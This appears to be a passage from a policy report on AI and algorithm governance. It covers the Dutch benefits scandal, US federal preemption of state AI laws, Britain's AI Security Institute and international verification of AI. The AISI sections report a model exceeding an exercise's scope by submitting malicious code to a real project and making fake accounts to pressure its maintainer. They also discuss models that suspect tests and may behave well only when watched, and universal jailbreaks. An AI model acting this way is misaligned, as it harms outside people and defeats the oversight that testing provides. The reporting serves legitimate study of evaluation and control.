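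Officials also withheld documents. The legal adviser's memo of March 2017 did not reach Wiebes. Parliament later received a version without the most important passages, and got the full text only after the inquiry had read those passages aloud at a public hearing. The cabinet often justified such omissions by saying it was protecting civil servants' "personal policy views." This protection had a legitimate purpose, since officials may advise less frankly if they expect publication, but the inquiry found that ministries regularly applied the term too broadly.

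The institutions also deferred to one another. The benefits office saw the court's rulings as approval of its strict reading. In an early case, junior minister Frans Weekers had wanted to collect only the unpaid contribution, but he gave way when officials told him the 2012 ruling left no choice. The finance ministry ran the scheme and the social affairs ministry set the rules, so each could wait for the other to propose a change.

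Parents could not break this circle because they did not know why the office had picked them, and neither did the caseworkers. Ministers and parliament had the common-cause problem described earlier, since both relied on what the tax authority told them. Progress came from a lawyer with several clients, a person who tipped off the data protection authority, and reporters, all of whom had information that the tax authority had not selected.

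### What has changed since

In December 2022 the government opened a public register where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. An entry that listed nationality as a risk indicator would have alerted outsiders years earlier. But each body writes its own entries, and registration was voluntary when the register opened. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, counted 433 AI systems across 70 central government organizations. Only 5 percent were in the register, and the organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

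The Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms in 2022, and six failed its basic requirements. Such auditors can inspect a system without waiting for a victim to complain, which makes them especially useful against hidden discrimination. However, they inspect only a small sample of systems and cannot order a ministry to switch one off.

Since January 2023, the data protection authority has had a unit that coordinates regulators' supervision of algorithms and regularly publishes reports on risks. Such a unit might have helped in 2013, when the deputy ombudsman had doubts but no technical staff to test them. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will add duties for public authorities that use high-risk systems.

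These reforms have not ended the practice. In 2024 the education minister apologized for the student grant agency's use of a risk model that indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. Journalists had exposed that case too. In May 2026 a commission urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

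Compensation is still unfinished. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the suppressed 2017 memo, is now the junior minister in charge of it. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections are pending and the budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Officials have completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, as 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) shows. Most of the remaining work is on claims for additional damage.

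Four in five parents with such claims choose a foundation that hears their story in person rather than a faster online procedure. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation settles about 300 claims a month and needs to settle at least 675 to keep the target within reach. At 675 a month, it would settle about 10,000 claims in the 15 months from October 2026, whereas at 300 a month it would need until the middle of 2029.

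The state's liability may also grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling published on November 25, 2026, in a case brought by the children of one wronged parent. The court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm the children themselves had suffered.

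## States, Congress and the White House on who may regulate AI developers

Congress could override California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois at any time. In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The main federal bills of mid-2026 would have overridden state laws on frontier models for at least three years. By December 2026, there were three newer proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place and give the federal government power to block a dangerous model.

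### Why an order cannot displace a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It comes from Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. Congress can preempt state law expressly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate something. Courts can also infer preemption if federal rules occupy a whole field, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

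An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and Article VI does not mention such orders. An order therefore cannot cancel a state law unless Congress has given the president that power. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has authorized them to regulate. No federal statute regulates the safety of frontier models, so there is very little federal law that SB 53 could conflict with.

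The federal government can still ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, for example because it places an undue burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the pork came from other states. SB 53 treats developers in Texas and San Francisco the same, so this argument would probably fail against it too.

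### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the order on a national AI policy framework, using executive action to pursue limits on state AI laws that Congress had refused to impose. In July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their money from a $42 billion federal broadband program, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

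The threat to funding is legally weak. Congress controls federal spending, and under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) conditions on a grant must be clear in advance and related to the grant's purpose. Congress created the broadband program to connect homes to the internet, which has little to do with how a company tests an AI model.

A weak threat can still influence a legislature. If a state expected $500 million in grants and saw a 20 percent chance of losing them, the expected loss would be $100 million. Legislators might decide a new AI law was not worth the risk, in which case no judge would examine the threat. The largest states don't seem to have reasoned this way. New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws in 2026, and California legislators have introduced stricter bills.

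### The suit against Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 law concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended effects that fall more heavily on one group. It exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

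In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side later that month. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to treat people differently by race and sex while excusing discrimination in favor of diversity.

The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, not preemption, and would have had the same claim if Trump had never signed the order. Even a complete victory would not have affected SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination.

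Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while legislators reconsidered it. In May, before any court had ruled on the department's argument, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that drops the disputed duties and relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions that affect them. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so a challenge to the replacement would need new claims.

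The lawsuit added to the pressure on Colorado, but how much is unclear. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, and companies had lobbied against it for two years. Federal intervention probably works best against a state law that already has opponents in the state.

### The argument over state power

The best argument for state laws is that the states have acted and Congress has not. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that three states have enacted oversight of frontier models. States can also try different rules and learn from one another, an idea that Justice Louis Brandeis made famous in 1932 when he compared them to laboratories. For example, only Illinois will require annual audits, so legislators elsewhere can then see whether audits find problems that companies' own reports miss.

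Companies object to the cost and confusion of many different laws. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act because it offered uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork," according to his statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

State laws can impose different duties on AI developers without conflicting. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports also meets California's longer one. Two laws would conflict if one required a company to publish something that the other required it to keep secret. The existing state laws on frontier AI are too similar for this to be much of a problem, but fifty separate laws might differ enough to make it one.

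The burden also depends on the size of the company. Suppose each state's law costs a developer $2 million a year. Fifty such laws would cost $100 million, which is 0.5 percent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but twice the annual revenue of a company with $50 million. That is a good reason to exempt small companies, but a much weaker reason to exempt OpenAI. SB 53 already exempts small companies from most of its duties.

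A more serious objection is that a state's rules can affect people elsewhere who had no vote on them. About one American in nine lives in California. If the state limited how fast developers could increase their models' capabilities, as SB 27 would allow, progress would also slow for people in Ohio, who had no vote on who set the limit. They would also be protected if the limit prevented a disaster. Congress can override a state that goes too far, but states have no similar power over a federal law that preempts their own. This favors leaving states free to act at least until a working federal system exists.

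A federal law's effect depends largely on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor requires every developer to meet the federal standard and lets states add to it, while a ceiling bars states from adding anything. A ceiling gives companies the uniformity they want but makes everyone depend on one regulator, which a president can weaken by appointing the wrong person.

### Four federal proposals

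In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state laws, and Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan. The draft would stop states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but would let them regulate how people use and deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission opposed the draft, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

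The same two sponsors introduced a shorter bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte, though they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the last three proposals and finds that none would preempt stronger state laws.

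| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Testing or approval | Checks by licensed private verifiers | Yearly audits; licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Approval before release, with private verifiers | Tests by government evaluators inside companies; federal safety standards |
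| Power to block release | None as strong as in the July bill | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, commerce secretary |
| State law | No state laws on model development for three years | No new state duties in three areas, with no end date; the revised bill spares stronger state laws | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Review of the regulator | Federal courts, under general law | A hearing in the department, then federal courts in Washington | Federal courts, under general law | Federal courts, under general law; sponsors promise due process |

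"General law" in the last row means the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies challenge a federal agency's final decisions unless Congress provides otherwise.

The proposals' treatment of state law changed quickly. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy also wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of such a bill. But its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress, and the president could veto it.

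### What the July bill would have done to the states

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers existing duties, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets.

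Under the July wording, AB 1, which would place outside evaluators in AI companies, would probably fall under the clause on audits. SB 27's limits on computing power might survive, because a limit is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The June draft would have been more likely to displace both, since both concern how companies develop models. The narrower July wording would have removed the states' means of monitoring developers, but might have left states some power to restrain them.

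In exchange, the country would have gained a better definition of a serious incident. Unlike SB 53, the July bill would make a developer report any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified. The maximum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

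State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue under the federal law, but a federal suit over the same violation would block a new state suit and suspend an existing one. Madison's "double security" works only if one government can act when the other is lenient, and a state might be unable to seek more if the Justice Department brought a case and settled it for a small penalty.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considered the July bill an improvement on the June draft but opposed its preemption of state safeguards. It also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a serious incident confidentially, but it doesn't protect an employee from being fired for doing so. The June draft included a ban on retaliation, and dropping it was a mistake, because employees are among the few sources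 of information that a company does not control.

### Who would check the regulator

Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or in-house use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 to decide. The secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new written finding.

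Such an order would expire automatically, unlike the export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June. The secretary would also have to describe the risk, state what would end the order and send Congress a copy within three days.

The weak point is that a company could not challenge the evidence in court until the secretary issues a final order. Before then, courts may hear only constitutional claims. A 45-day wait would cost the developer in the earlier example $450 million, at $10 million in lost sales for each day offline. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so similar controls could be imposed and lifted without any court examining the facts. Letting a judge hear an urgent challenge within a week would protect companies better and barely slow the government, because the order could stay in force in the meantime.

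The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. How well this protects developers from improvised orders depends on the reason officials give. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June letter partly by citing the danger of foreign military intelligence, and another secretary could do the same to avoid the new procedure.

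The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who runs the system day to day, without needing the Senate's approval. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would have had difficulty protecting the head of an AI regulator from dismissal anyway. Requiring Senate confirmation would at least give another branch a say in who gets the job, and the court's reasoning about removal does not prevent this.

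### A test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law in June 2026, which it called "reverse federalism." Under the plan, Congress would copy the main ideas of the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A stronger CAISI would test the most capable models. By late November OpenAI's leaders were also calling for standards to keep people in control of AI as it approaches superintelligence.

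The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considers the June plan's testing flawed because CAISI could not block a release and a company could go ahead once the test deadline had passed. The test would therefore constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out in time.

CAISI could quickly run out of testing capacity. It receives $15 million a year (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), enough for 30 specialists if each costs $500,000 a year, including computing. For illustration, suppose that the industry releases 24 major models a year and that a proper test takes ten specialists 30 days, which is also the deadline. CAISI could then run only three tests at once, although its yearly total of about 36 would exceed the number of releases.

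But companies often release models close together to keep up with their rivals. If eight arrive in the same month, CAISI can test three, and the other five go on sale untested. If a test finds a serious flaw 60 percent of the time, the chance of catching one in any given model that month is

*(3 ÷ 8) × 0.6 ≈ 23 percent*.

A company that wanted to hide a flaw could also choose a month when CAISI was busy. Even if CAISI found the flaw, the company could release the model unless another authority intervened.

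The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay experts more than normal federal salaries. At the same cost per person, $100 million would pay for 200 specialists and 20 tests at once, enough for the busy month. But an authorization only permits the spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide. A future Congress could end the testing by cutting the budget, without repealing the law.

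The rule on deadlines also determines who is harmed by a shortage of staff. Suppose that companies needed CAISI's approval and the same eight models arrived at an office with 30 specialists. The first three reviews would finish after 30 days, the next three after 60 and the last two after 90. Beyond the normal 30-day review, the companies would lose a combined 210 days of sales on the five late models, or $2.1 billion at $10 million a day. They would then have a strong reason to support the extra $85 million a year for CAISI, which they would lack if they could release untested models when time ran out.

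American drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 the manufacturer of thalidomide, a sedative, applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the agency, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete. Each time, the company had to resubmit and the 60 days started again. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a new drug. In 1992, after long complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers.

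AI law could borrow from both periods. The time limit for testing could start to run only when the tester has everything it needs, as it did in Kelsey's case, and fees could pay for enough staff to meet it. A quick first test could allow most models to be released on time and hold back only those with dangerous abilities.

Using private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act does, moves the staffing costs to the companies but doesn't remove the problem. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work, so an under secretary who licensed nobody could postpone the duty indefinitely. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on the supply of verifiers. Legislators would therefore notice a shortage, but they would have to pass another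 law to fix it.

Verifiers also have limited power. A verifier that finds a company's safeguards inadequate can recommend changes, and the company must answer in writing. The July bill penalizes a company for failing to answer, but not for rejecting the advice. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. For any lesser danger, the company can release the model without penalty.

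### The case against mandatory approval

Requiring approval would solve the problem of untested releases, but it has costs of its own. Suppose that the government reviews 20 models a year for 60 days each, and that each day of delay costs $10 million. The total is

*20 × 60 × $10 million = $12 billion a year*.

If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, approval is worth this price when it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 1.2 percentage points. If the worst outcome is a $10 billion cyberattack, approval is not worth the price even if it prevents one every year. The calculation leaves out deaths and what users lose by waiting. It still suggests that approval makes sense for a few models with extreme risks, and much less for ordinary releases.

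Opponents also doubt that officials would know what to approve. Aircraft regulators have decades of accident data and agreed engineering standards, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI model will behave safely once millions of people are using it. Regulators also tend to be too cautious, because they are blamed when a model they approve causes harm but rarely hear from the people a delayed model would have helped. Requiring approval could also reduce competition, because large companies can wait out delays more easily than new ones.

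Officials could also abuse an approval power for political ends, and critics already see this danger in the administration's informal reviews. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalize the current approach. That would be an improvement only if officials had to publish the standard, give written reasons and defend a refusal in court. Without those protections, licensing would strengthen the power the president already has.

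Approval before release would also miss models that a company keeps in-house, such as the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act would cover these by requiring tests before in-house use as well. It would also let CAISI require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other rules would take effect only after 18 months, by which time several new generations of models may be in use.

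## Britain's AI Security Institute and checks between countries

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the most capable American AI models before their public release. No British law requires companies to submit them, so the institute relies on agreements with developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute, and Anthropic withheld one. If an ally can lose access that easily, rivals such as the United States and China would find it much harder to check each other's AI development.

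### Testing by agreement

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister answers for it in Parliament. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Its testers examine what a malicious user could do with a model, how hard it is to get past its safeguards, and whether the model stays within the limits people give it.

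The institute tests models before and after release and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, another government announcement, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak," a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The institute's private feedback may have contributed to this increase, but developers also have their own testers. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

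AISI cannot delay a release, order a fix or impose a fine. If a developer ignored its warning, AISI could publish its findings, but the developer might then refuse to share its next model. In Bovens's terms, the institute can ask questions and pass judgment, but it cannot impose sanctions itself. The EU's AI Office can legally demand the access that AISI has to request, but it may lack the staff to use that access. By contrast, Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

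### An accident in the institute's own tests

In July 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 actions that went beyond their instructions during AISI's own hacking exercises (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

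Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. The test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models. Turning them off helps testers measure what a model can do, but it makes isolating the test more important.

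AISI published a report on August 4 and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with these changes. By October 1 AISI could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI was more open about its failure than the law required of AI companies, but it investigated itself. Anthropic did a separate analysis, but it had a stake in how people judged its model.

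Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation for AISI, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

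### Models that suspect a test

A test can also be less informative when the model believes it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

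Testers use a model's behavior in a test to predict what it will do elsewhere. The prediction fails if the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, as a driver may slow down only near a speed camera. Suppose that officials think a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one that suspects nothing passes 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

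*(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 5 percent*.

Now suppose that a dangerous model suspects a test 96 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass in 96.8 percent of cases, and the same calculation gives

*(0.2 × 0.968) ÷ (0.2 × 0.968 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 19 percent*.

The officials began at 20 percent, so a pass has told them almost nothing.

This example is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and behave no differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) therefore separates evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way regardless. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gave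 little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

Suspicion can also make behavior worse, as it may have done when Mythos 5 decided that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was simulated. This is sensible, since a model that makes that mistake in a test could also make it in ordinary use. Failing a test is therefore still important evidence, even though passing one is weaker evidence of good behavior than it used to be.

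Testers can partly measure the effect by running the same task with stronger and weaker hints that it is a test. They can also compare test results with the model's behavior after release. Both methods require long-term access, and the second also requires records that only the developer holds.

### When Washington and London disagree

The request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that officials wanted to test each model and secure American systems before sharing the model with partners. One official said this was "because they're American companies." Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined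 to submit a model.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. AISI was able to test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

The American position had some merit, because every additional tester is another place from which a dangerous model could leak. In addition, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, which has its own uses for a model that finds security flaws. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that protects American systems can leave British ones exposed.

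A second government's tests are also valuable to Americans. The administration had told CAISI, its own civilian testing body, to pause public reports in June, but it has no such authority over AISI. In the redundancy model, a foreign tester adds the most when it examines the AI model itself and can publish what it finds, because one government then can't suppress all the bad news. Britain's own interests could still bias its tests, since it wants investment from the companies it examines.

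It is unclear whether the unpublished US framework for pre-release testing bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner listed this among the open questions on October 13, after the reported reversal. If the framework does bar sharing, AISI's access is an exception that officials can withdraw. If it does not, the government could still use export controls to block access. The June order against Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, which would have included AISI's British staff.

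The think tank RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics and into national security. An ally has little chance to object to a decision it hears about afterwards. A written agreement could give American officials a fixed period to test a model first and then guarantee AISI's access. Britain could also require testing by law before a model goes on sale there, but a company might then launch later in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States.

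### The network of institutes

AISI also works through an international network, which governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The EU takes part through its AI Office. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

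Its most practical work is joint testing. In the first exercise, members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to learn how far the results depended on each institute's methods. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one words a question differently or allows the model more attempts, so without common methods, a government could dismiss another country's warning as a result of how the test was run.

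The network cannot compel a company to submit a model, and it cannot inspect a member's government. Members cooperate more closely through bilateral agreements, such as AISI's agreements with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. The network does not include China, the country whose AI development the United States most wants to observe. China was not a founding member, although it has a counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

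### What a state would have to observe

Testing reveals what a particular model can do, but if the United States and China promised each other not to train models above a certain size, each would also need to know that the other had no secret project. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for this in which states would ban training runs above a computing threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and let other countries verify that they had done so.

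| What to observe | Why it is feasible | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips | Production spreading to more places |
| Existing chips and data centers | Large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power | Smuggling, stockpiles and closed military sites |
| Training runs | Monitoring equipment may be able to distinguish training from ordinary use | Tampering, or training spread across many small sites |
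| Research | Few people can advance the most capable models | Secret state programs, or AI that does the research itself |

A simple calculation shows why existing chips matter so much. Suppose that a state hides 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, would take

*10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds*,

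or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. The larger site would be easier to spot from its buildings and power supply, but inspectors would have only a month to find it and respond.

Each state must also convince its rival that it is hiding nothing. Barnett notes that an honest government may still refuse to open a military data center to inspectors, and the rival cannot tell whether that government is cheating. If neither side trusts the monitoring equipment, they could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing, but the chips could no longer do useful work.

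### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced similar problems since 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. They measure and count material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month.

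Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that they are hard to make, and states could count them at the factory and track them afterwards. But the IAEA's experience in Iraq shows that inspectors can't rely on a state's declarations alone. Iraq ran a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered it after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places. AI inspectors would need that access from the start.

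The comparison fails in several respects. Plutonium cannot be copied, but the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A state could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors, and they would have no way to know whether it had kept a copy. Barnett adds that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of preventing a dangerous model than of controlling one that already exists.

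The amount of plutonium in a bomb also stays much the same, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take

*100,000 ÷ r^t*

chips after *t* years, for a run of the same length. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. At the lowest estimate, the number falls to about 3,700 after three years. At the highest, it falls to about 28 after two. An inspection system that looked only for huge data centers would stop working within a few years in the first case and within about a year in the second.

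Perhaps the biggest difference is political. An AI agreement would have to check the United States and China first, while the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. If the IAEA finds a violation, it can report it to the UN Security Council, where either country could veto a response.

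Arms control between rivals is a closer precedent. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory for years. The two governments were hostile to each other but accepted the inspections because both wanted the treaty. Missiles were easier to monitor than AI, though, because a missile is too big to leave a factory unnoticed and the inspectors didn't need to know what anyone was computing inside.

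### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. A letter from AISI's leaders had told him the day before that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails:

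- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will pursue the compact in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the group's meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

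The announcement named no government that had agreed to the compact, and no formal American or Chinese reply was publicly known in the following days. President Trump's earlier remarks suggest that the third guardrail will be the hardest for Washington. Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that he had said "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. But his AI task force had already told developers to disclose incidents, which is close to the second guardrail.

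China signed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, which called for cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. In 2025 it proposed its own world AI cooperation organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. It might therefore accept broad principles but resist standards written by a British institute. The G20 works by consensus and its statements are not legally binding, so either country could block the text or sign it and do little.

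As announced, the compact mainly concerns how companies behave. None of its guardrails commits a government to let another government inspect its data centers or military projects. "Humans must always retain control" is also too vague to verify, because no inspector could tell when a country had broken the promise. Incident reports and independent testing would still be useful, and agreeing on them might build some of the trust that inspections require.

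### The argument against waiting

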